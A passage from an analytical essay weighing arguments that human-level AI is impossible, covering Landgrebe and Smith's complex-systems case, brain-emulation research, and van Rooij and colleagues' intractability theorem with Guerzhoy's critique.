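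| Force overlay | Several of the four basic forces of physics act together | Simmering soup, whose motion depends on gravity and on electric forces between molecules |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not reveal what one particular case will do | A gambler who goes bankrupt at a game with a good average payout |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | A pan of water on a lit stove, unlike a cup of tea going cold |
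| Context dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting, and so does what the system can do | A conversation at a party when another guest joins in |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large differences later | A pinball, which takes a different route after a slightly harder shot |

A system with none of these properties is a "logic system", which mathematics can predict well. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts phones, cars and the solar system as non-complex, and every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange as complex. He says the Chernobyl power station was non-complex in normal operation and became complex with the power surge of 26 April 1986.

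Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex. By that standard the brain is certainly complex, since it is a driven system, one that runs on a constant supply of energy. But the same standard makes the claim that nobody can model complex systems much too strong. A battery-powered clock is also a driven system, and it is easy to model. Even the solar system would count as complex, because it is chaotic over tens of millions of years.

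Simon therefore takes the argument to be about systems with all seven properties. This reading makes the claim about modelling more plausible, but it requires evidence that the brain has all seven. He notes that researchers still debate how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

### What a gamble shows about averages

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base most of their case on non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a gamble in which a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run nearly every player loses about 5 per cent a round. If each player starts with £100, the typical player has about 50p after 100 rounds, while a few enormous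 winners raise the average to about £13,000.

Machine learning relies on averages over past data. It assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data, meaning that the same things occur equally often in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee that a model will perform well in the future.

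Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning from the past carries no guarantees, but people also learn from a past that may not resemble the future, and they usually manage. A short program can reproduce both the gamble's rising average and the typical player's ruin, so non-ergodicity by itself does not make a system impossible to simulate. Landgrebe and Smith caution that this does not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack the recurrent patterns a model needs. Their objection therefore applies to systems whose rules are unknown or keep changing.

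### An unpredictable path with predictable habits

A simple model of an insect population shows how chaos can defeat a forecast without defeating a simulation. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and let next year's population be 4x(1 − x). A small population grows quickly, and a crowded one crashes. Two runs that start almost identically soon have nothing in common:

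| Year | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap doubles each year on average until it is as large as the populations themselves. Counting the insects a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

The population's typical behaviour is much easier to find. Over a long run, the population is below a tenth of its maximum in about 20 per cent of years and above nine tenths in another 20 per cent, and it averages half the maximum. Almost every starting value gives these figures. A simulation that starts with a slightly wrong count cannot predict the population in year 20, but it will still show correctly how often the population crashes.

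Landgrebe and Smith, in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, say that predictive models rely on regularities in a system's behaviour and that most systems do not behave regularly. Yet the insects' behaviour looks irregular even though one line of arithmetic generates it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that the rule for the insects never changes, whereas a brain rewires itself as it learns. A model of the brain would have to include the rules for this rewiring, which neuroscientists only partly know.

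### Which of the two does a mind need?

Simon applies the same distinction to hurricanes. Forecasters may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an AGI only has to be a working mind of the right general kind, although someone who wants to upload their own mind may need a copy of their particular brain.

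An emulation that drifts away from the brain it copies through small random differences has not failed as a mind, because a real brain would not repeat itself exactly either. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are noisy and often fail to pass a signal on. If someone could live the same morning twice, this noise would probably lead to different thoughts by lunchtime, but the person would be equally intelligent both times.

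"Typical behaviour" must mean more than correct averages, however. A simulated brain could have the right average level of activity and still be unable to add two numbers. The simulation would also have to preserve whatever organisation makes thinking work, and nobody knows how much detail that requires. Landgrebe and Smith think it requires the whole system, and they point out that drugs and partial disorders are enough to impair the brain. But some children still learn to speak and read after surgeons remove half their brain, so the brain seems to tolerate some changes much better than others.

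In earlier work, Landgrebe and Smith also argued that people cope with complex surroundings such as weather and markets, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of them, which nobody can build. Simon replies that if people do cope with hurricanes and market crashes, they do it with rough and often mistaken ideas, so rough models are enough. If people do not cope with them, an AGI does not need to either.

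Landgrebe and Smith have replied that the book does not use this argument, and they accept that Simon's version of it is flawed. But they come close to it again in their 2026 paper. They write that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, but a human brain is not such a model either. If the simulation had working senses and limbs, it would cope about as well as the person whose brain it copied.

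### In what sense is it impossible?

Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no possible mathematics could. Their conclusion depends on the second claim, but they argue only for the first. As an example of this kind of impossibility, they cite the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. An AGI also would not break a known law of physics, as a perpetual motion machine would.

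He also suspects that they come close to defining complex systems as systems nobody can predict. If so, the claim that nobody can model complex systems is almost true by definition, and calling the brain complex assumes what they need to prove.

Saba (2022) makes a similar point about the future in a review that shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI, but he objects that "never" is a very long time and that someone may discover the mathematics that minds require. Separately, he thinks people can build systems that they cannot model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that discovering this mathematics would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus, that the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never come, and that nobody has even a proposal for it. Smith says in University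 at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), "We are not holding our breath." Their doubt may be sensible, but it does not prove that the mathematics will never be found, and Rapaport notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

His other main objection is that a model can be useful without being perfect. People also have to act on incomplete pictures of the world, because a creature that attended to everything could not act at all. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody knows how to emulate intelligence, even a parrot's, "at any level of exactness". This reply makes their position bolder, since any useful approximation would now count against it.

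In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument that brains are physical and therefore computable. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, and that nobody could measure that state. They add that they do not claim a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known.

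This is a large concession, because in 2022 they wrote that the obstacle was not a shortcoming of data, hardware or human brains. If the problem is now that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements, Rapaport was right that the impossibility is practical, and better instruments could lessen the problem. The number of particles is also a smaller obstacle than it seems. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking every atom in it, and nobody has shown that thought depends on the position of every particle in the brain.

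### Chalmers's case for emulation

Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI on emulating the brain, which he regards as a machine. Landgrebe and Smith don't call the brain a machine, because they reserve that word for logic systems that people design, but they agree with Chalmers that nothing non-physical happens in it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will be able to emulate the brain, and they set different standards for success. Chalmers asks for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. That is closer to getting the insects' crashes right on average than to predicting year 20.

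His standard still has to be achievable, and the evidence on that so far comes from small animals. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) remarked that nobody had yet been able to model the worm's behaviour, even with so few neurons and a complete map. In the same year Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton reported one reason. They stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the others often responded differently from what the wiring suggested. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not directly connected to, and the wiring map does not include these signals.

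A Chinese team went further in 2024 with BAAIWorm, which connected a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body. The virtual worm zigzagged towards food much as real worms do. It is still far from a complete worm, because this is one behaviour out of many and the team adjusted the model to fit recorded activity.

Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a very crude simulation, in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that real flies use to start feeding. The model left out hormones, learning and much of the cell biology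 that Landgrebe and Smith consider essential.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body and showed the body walking, grooming and feeding. The demonstration looked more complete than it was, because ready-made controllers moved the legs. The 2024 map covers only the brain, but the circuits that control a fly's legs are in its nerve cord. A map published in 2025 covers both the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, so future models can include those circuits.

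Also in 2025, the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A related model, trained on how mouse neurons respond to natural films, also predicted their responses to quite different kinds of image. This is a small counterexample to the idea that a model of brain activity must fail outside its training data.

These models are all partial, as Landgrebe and Smith could point out, but they are useful approximations. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, unless a fly's feeding involves no intelligence. Emulating a human brain therefore doesn't look impossible, but it is still a very long way off. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of any mammal in this detail.

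### How the predictions have fared

None of the leading AI systems of 2026 emulates a brain, so they are a direct test of the claim that emulation is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith have made several predictions about what machines of any kind could not do.

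The clearest prediction concerns open conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly. They argued that human dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone to collect enough data, and that much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine cannot recover it from the words alone. They repeated the prediction in their 2022 book and, as Rapaport quotes it, expected machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

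ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after the book. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that such systems have shown, as Turing wanted to, that a machine can learn from experience to do well at tasks once thought purely human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

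The data turned out to be sufficient for convincing conversation, at least for a few minutes. Landgrebe and Smith still deny that chatbots can sustain a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs, and five-minute chats do not settle that harder question. But Smith now lists "language production and interpretation" among the few tasks where narrow AI has already succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

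The book held self-driving cars to a standard of reliability that only a mathematical proof can meet. Rapaport replied that they only need to be as safe as human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has had a good deal of success without such a proof. It now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its researchers report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. However, this is the company's own analysis, and its cars work only in areas it has prepared for.

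In 2024 Smith listed further tasks at which he believed narrow AI would "forever" have no success of any sort. They include settling disputes, questioning witnesses after a traffic accident, managing a company, commanding a special forces squadron, any creative task, and reading medical scans to diagnose and treat disease. There was already evidence against the prediction about scans. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. This refutes "no success of any sort", but doctors still made the final decisions, so it does not show that a machine can do the whole job. The predictions about companies and squadrons are harder to test, since few people would put a machine in charge of either.

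The claim about crows has held up better. A crow finds food, avoids predators and solves physical problems in places it has never seen, and no robot comes close to doing all of this. Smith is right that machines lag behind in physical tasks. But the prediction was about cognition in general, and a system that can prove new theorems but can't forage is better than a crow at some tasks and worse at others.

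Landgrebe and Smith respond to such evidence by arguing that tests of AI are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, a strong sign that the answers were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to limit such leaks, when it was released, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the older test.

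Leaked answers inflate scores, which is a good reason to distrust many impressive results. But some of the flaws the audit found lower scores, because the tests reject correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro also contains longer and harder tasks.

Leaks are also a poor explanation for new mathematics, because a model cannot memorise a proof that nobody has written. Landgrebe and Smith have said that a machine's output cannot be genuinely creative, because the machine's human makers are as responsible for that output as the builders of Cologne Cathedral were for the cathedral. On that view, no theorem a machine proves could count as evidence against their claim, but the view also gives no reason to expect machines to stop proving theorems.

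## Is it provably infeasible to learn human-level cognition from data?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can write down a mathematical model of a mind. AI companies instead train networks on examples of what people have written and done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have a mathematical proof that this cannot lead to human-like cognition in practice.

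They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they have no objection in principle to a computer with a mind. They claim that finding the right program from data is intractable, meaning that the time or other resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which resembles a human mind until someone tests it carefully. If they are right, the first step of Chalmers's argument, that there will be human-level AI before long, fails for the method that companies are using.

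### What makes a problem intractable?

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. They usually count a problem as tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ ("polynomial time"). If the number of steps doubles with every unit added to n, even fairly small problems take too long to solve. The table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

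| Size of problem (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a millionth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | a thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In sudoku, for example, a finished grid is easy to check, but finding it seems to require trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Proofs of intractability like this one therefore depend on P ≠ NP or a similar unproven assumption.

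### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real company has. She can draw as many error-free examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with what people do in them. She may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The program may also be quick to run, so the difficulty is entirely in finding it.

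Her task, AI-by-Learning, has this form. She receives a whole number K and a way of sampling from D. She must find a program A, at most K symbols long, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n binary digits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so the formula requires the program to pick a human behaviour slightly more often than chance, by a margin ε(n). Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n) or more.

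Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, of which people might show five, and describing a situation takes 1,000 bits. Random guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If both margins are 1/n, Dr Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 5.1 per cent of the time, and her method needs to find one only once in 1,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this very low standard for "human-like" because, if even this is intractable, a closer match should be harder still.

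### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine a source that produces strings of n zeros and ones, each followed by one extra digit. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: an efficient program of length k or less always predicts the extra digit correctly.
- Chance: no program of length k or less predicts it more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

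The problem is to tell which. The two possibilities are so different that this looks easy, but it is intractable. That follows from a result of 2022 by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
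2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call the strings "situations" and the extra digits "behaviours", and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on samples from the source. It produces a program.
4. Test this program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

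This procedure nearly always gives the right answer. In the "perfect" case, a good program exists, so M finds one with non-negligible probability. If M succeeds in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one success in 500 runs is more than 99 per cent. If the program it finds is right 51 per cent of the time, a million fresh samples are enough to distinguish it from a coin toss. In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted length can do noticeably better than a coin toss, so M cannot find one.

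If M is fast, every step is fast, so the procedure would solve an intractable problem quickly. That is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The limit on length matters because, in the "chance" case, a program longer than k might still predict the digits well, and the test in step 6 would then give the wrong answer. The theorem therefore covers engineers whose program can be no longer than the shortest good one. A company that can use a much bigger model has a different problem, which may be easier.

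### What the proof leaves out

Nothing in these six steps depends on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this is the central flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on some of the strange sources in Perfect-vs-Chance. That method would be enough for Dr Ingenia, but it could not be used in step 3, where M has to work on whatever source the problem supplies.

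Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns. It shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that some short, fast program could reproduce. This is true under the usual assumptions, but computer scientists have known roughly as much since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning.

To show that something must be wrong with the argument, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network learned to classify them far better than earlier programs had. The proof would go through unchanged, so it would imply that this task is intractable too. One could insist that the network succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds the clearly tractable task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same proof would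 imply that this is also intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, whereas people can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They stress this difference elsewhere in the paper, but the proof doesn't use it, since the cases of Perfect-vs-Chance in step 2 allow only two behaviours, 0 and 1.

Guerzhoy also disputes the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her problem easier than the real one. Perfect data make it easier, but she must also handle any distribution, which may make it much harder. The difficulty of her problem is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

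### A toy case: day, night and a secret key

Learning can be hard in general but easy in the cases that occur in nature. Suppose, for example, that a computer receives pictures labelled "day" or "night", each made of 100 black or white pixels, and has to learn to label new ones.

In the natural version, pictures taken by day contain more white pixels. The correct label is "day" if the number of white pixels reaches a cutoff that the computer isn't given. There are only 102 possible cutoffs, from 0, which makes every picture "day", to 101, which makes every picture "night". By a standard bound in learning theory, about 150 labelled pictures are enough to find a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. A computer can find such a rule almost instantly.

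In the artificial version, someone feeds each picture into a cipher with a secret key of 100 binary digits and uses one digit of the output as the label. The cipher together with its key is a short, fast program that labels every picture correctly. By the same bound, about 1,450 labelled pictures contain enough information to choose a good key from the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. But if the cipher is a good one, nobody knows a way to find such a key much faster than trying the keys one by one, which would take up to 40 trillion years at a billion keys a second.

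Learning short rules in general is hard, because a method that could learn every short rule would also be able to break this cipher. The computer that only has to tell day from night can still succeed, because it starts with the assumption that brightness matters. That assumption would do no better than guessing on the cipher's labels.

The toy case shows that the hardness of learning in general doesn't settle whether human behaviour is hard to learn. Human behaviour is much more complicated than a brightness cutoff, so it could still be hard to learn. That depends on whether it is more like the daylight pictures or more like the cipher.

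Guerzhoy makes the same point about SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. For example, a host may want to meet a list of requests such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob". If every request offers only two options, leaving out Ann forces the host to leave out Bob, which may force another choice. The host can follow these chains quickly. If requests may offer three options, every known method takes exponential time on the worst lists. Yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT problems with millions of variables, because real designs have a structure that the worst lists lack.

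Computer scientists are used to this gap between the worst case and the usual one. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

### What would a sound proof need?

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human cognition, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. He argues that any proof that such learning is infeasible has to overcome three obstacles.

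One problem is that the proof needs a mathematical definition of "human-like" that specifies which distributions could be human behaviour. Those distributions are highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues require only that a computer can sample from the distribution D in polynomial time. This requirement allows the cipher, as well as strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

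A proof must also account for inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. No method is best on every problem, but every pattern a program can produce has some method that suits it well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was built to detect small features that can appear anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Researchers may never find biases that suit human cognition as well, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

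Someone might try to avoid both problems by considering only part of human behaviour, such as the algorithms people carry out with pen and paper. These may include ciphers, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the cipher in the toy case. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. If they write down the intermediate steps and the training data include them, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task is hopeless but uninteresting, because people would fail at it too. When a clerk encrypts messages with a secret key, nobody thinks that other people lack human intelligence because they cannot guess it. A human-level machine would need only to follow the cipher when given the key, as the clerk does.

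Even if human behaviour does turn out to contain a hard core, NP-hardness describes what happens as n grows without limit and does not establish the size at which computation becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues write that situations of real-world complexity are already large enough to need "astronomical" resources, but the theorem gives no figure for human behaviour. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far when it says that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since modern cryptography relies on hard problems. But its reason, that such results mostly concern fully general solutions in the limit, is a good one here.

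### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij presented the theorem more cautiously in a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a site about Dutch language and literature. In that version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Suitable assumptions might therefore make it tractable, as Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias suggests.

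Van Rooij and Guest restated the claim more boldly in 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They treat the intractability of AGI through machine learning as established and say that the sun will die out before people create AGI. They don't answer Guerzhoy's objection, although his critique has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original theorem.

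Some of the wording became more careful before publication. A draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published article says that they cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way, meaning across all the kinds of situation that people handle. A footnote in the draft acknowledged that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-defined tasks.

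This retreat is sensible because the original standard was so low. If the text so far is treated as the situation and the next word as the behaviour, language models predict the next word in unfamiliar writing far more often than random guessing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that success on problems of one size doesn't show that a method will keep working as situations become more complex. That is correct, but it also means the theorem cannot show that any particular system is a decoy.

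Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether present systems are decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests in which apparently human-like systems failed when researchers probed them harder, for example on less common features of language. These tests are good evidence about the systems of that time, which are now several generations old. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This comes close to dismissing later successes in advance, which would be a mistake.

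Their warning to psychologists is better supported, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, and a machine that predicts what people will do may likewise explain nothing about how they think. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and inferring the process from the behaviour is a hard problem in its own right, which de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij have analysed with Patricia Rich.

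### Not computable, not representable or not learnable

Arguments that machines "cannot" do something often conflate several claims. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments about language models into five types. The examples in the table are simpler than Guerzhoy's.

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program can do it | Deciding for every program whether it will ever stop |
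| Intractable | A program can do it, but running the program takes too long | Perfect play at chess on larger and larger boards |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but no feasible amount of training finds it | Recovering a cipher's secret key from examples |
| Unrepresentable | This kind of model is too simple to contain the program | Adding long numbers by looking only at the last three symbols |
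| Category error | The task is not a computation at all | Digesting a meal, which a simulated stomach cannot do |

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem belongs in the first row, or in the last row when he suggests that the brain works in a way no ordinary computer does. The Ingenia Theorem belongs in the third row. According to the theorem, a suitable program may exist and run quickly, but no one can find it by learning from examples.

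The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words, belongs in the fourth row if it means that language models are like n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, and it is too simple for human-level language. Large neural networks are much more flexible. Mathematicians have proved that big enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so it is hard to argue that a network could not contain the right program. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments therefore become claims about learning. For example, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a model of the world, the question is whether they can learn one from text.

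A better training method could answer the claim that a task is unlearnable, but not the claim that it is uncomputable. Whether a task can be learned depends on the data, the method and the size of the model, all of which can change. A robot that explores the world, for example, receives different data from a model trained on text.

### Does evolution refute the claim?

Guerzhoy also points out that evolution produced human-level language, which counts against the view that no physical process could feasibly do so. If the task is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, since a minority of experts already do.

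NP-hardness does not imply that every case of a problem is hard. Evolution may have succeeded because its particular task was not one of the hard cases, which would require neither P = NP nor a miracle. The example of evolution also has little direct bearing on AI-by-Learning, which involves copying existing behaviour from samples. Evolution only had to produce organisms that survived and reproduced, and human intelligence was one result.

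Evolution counts against the broader claim in the abstract of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically" intractable. It is a physical process, and it produced human cognition. But it took billions of years and a whole planet, so this is little evidence that a company can do it in a decade.

### Must a machine be human-like to surpass people?

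In AI-by-Learning, an answer succeeds only if a person might have given it. A calculator that multiplies two 20-digit numbers in a millionth of a second fails by that standard, because no person behaves like that. The singularity hypothesis is about machines that outperform people, possibly by behaving differently, as Deep Blue did at chess.

The board game Go is an even clearer example. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human examples. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, although it was worse at imitating human play than many weaker programs.

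The theorem's proof doesn't depend on what B_s means, so it would also apply if B_s stood for good behaviours instead of human ones. But this extended theorem would imply that learning to play Go well is intractable, and machines have learned to do that. It would have the same flaw as the original, because it would treat a structured task as if it were an arbitrary one.

Human-likeness matters for some tasks, such as persuading, teaching and negotiating, which require a machine to anticipate how people react. But Good's feedback loop needs only skill at designing AI systems, and engineers can judge a design by training the new system and measuring what it can do, whether or not a person would have thought of the design.

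## Must people understand a mind in order to build one?

Engineers can measure what an AI system does without knowing how it works. Some sceptics think they will never have a system of human ability to measure, because people would have to understand a mind before they could build one. In outline, the argument is:

1. To build a machine with general intelligence, people must first be able to model such intelligence.
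2. Minds are beyond human modelling.
3. So people cannot build such a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith defend the second premise with a claim about the mathematics of complex systems. Other versions of the argument rely on different limits, and each needs an extra premise to get from "people cannot understand a mind" to "people cannot build one".

| Limit on understanding | Premise needed to rule out building |
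|---|---|
| Brain science gets harder as it advances | Software of human ability requires an advanced science of the mind |
| No mind can hold a complete model of itself | The builder must hold the whole design in one head |
| A mind's program would be too large and messy to check | Builders must verify a program before it can work |
| Nobody can reliably infer a mechanism from behaviour | Builders need a short, correct description of the mechanism |
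| A program cannot output much more complexity than it contains | More ability requires more complexity, and no information comes in from outside |

Supporters of the singularity hypothesis often treat human intelligence as a tipping point, because people are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that they are assuming what they need to show, since people may or may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start runaway growth in intelligence. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth improbable, partly because even those machines might not be intelligent enough to start it. How clever the builders need to be depends largely on how much they have to understand about the mind they are building.

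### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. Faster computers would not be enough, they wrote, because someone also has to create the software, and that requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected this understanding to come slowly, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the complexity brake. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

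Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects the brake to an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that working out the interactions among 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take around 10 million years, even if computers kept improving at their usual rate. The estimate is so high because it counts every way of dividing the neurons into groups. Ten parts can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and a hundred parts in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways. But if the hundred parts form ten separate modules of ten, someone who studies one module at a time has only about 1.2 million groupings to consider. The brain is at least partly modular, so the brake may be much weaker than Koch's estimate implies.

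AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software from Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would slow both understanding the brain and starting from scratch. They rejected duplication because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they work together. They argued that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from an anatomical diagram alone, a comparison recounted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The roundworm *C. elegans* is evidence against this, since biologists had its wiring diagram for decades and still could not reproduce its behaviour.

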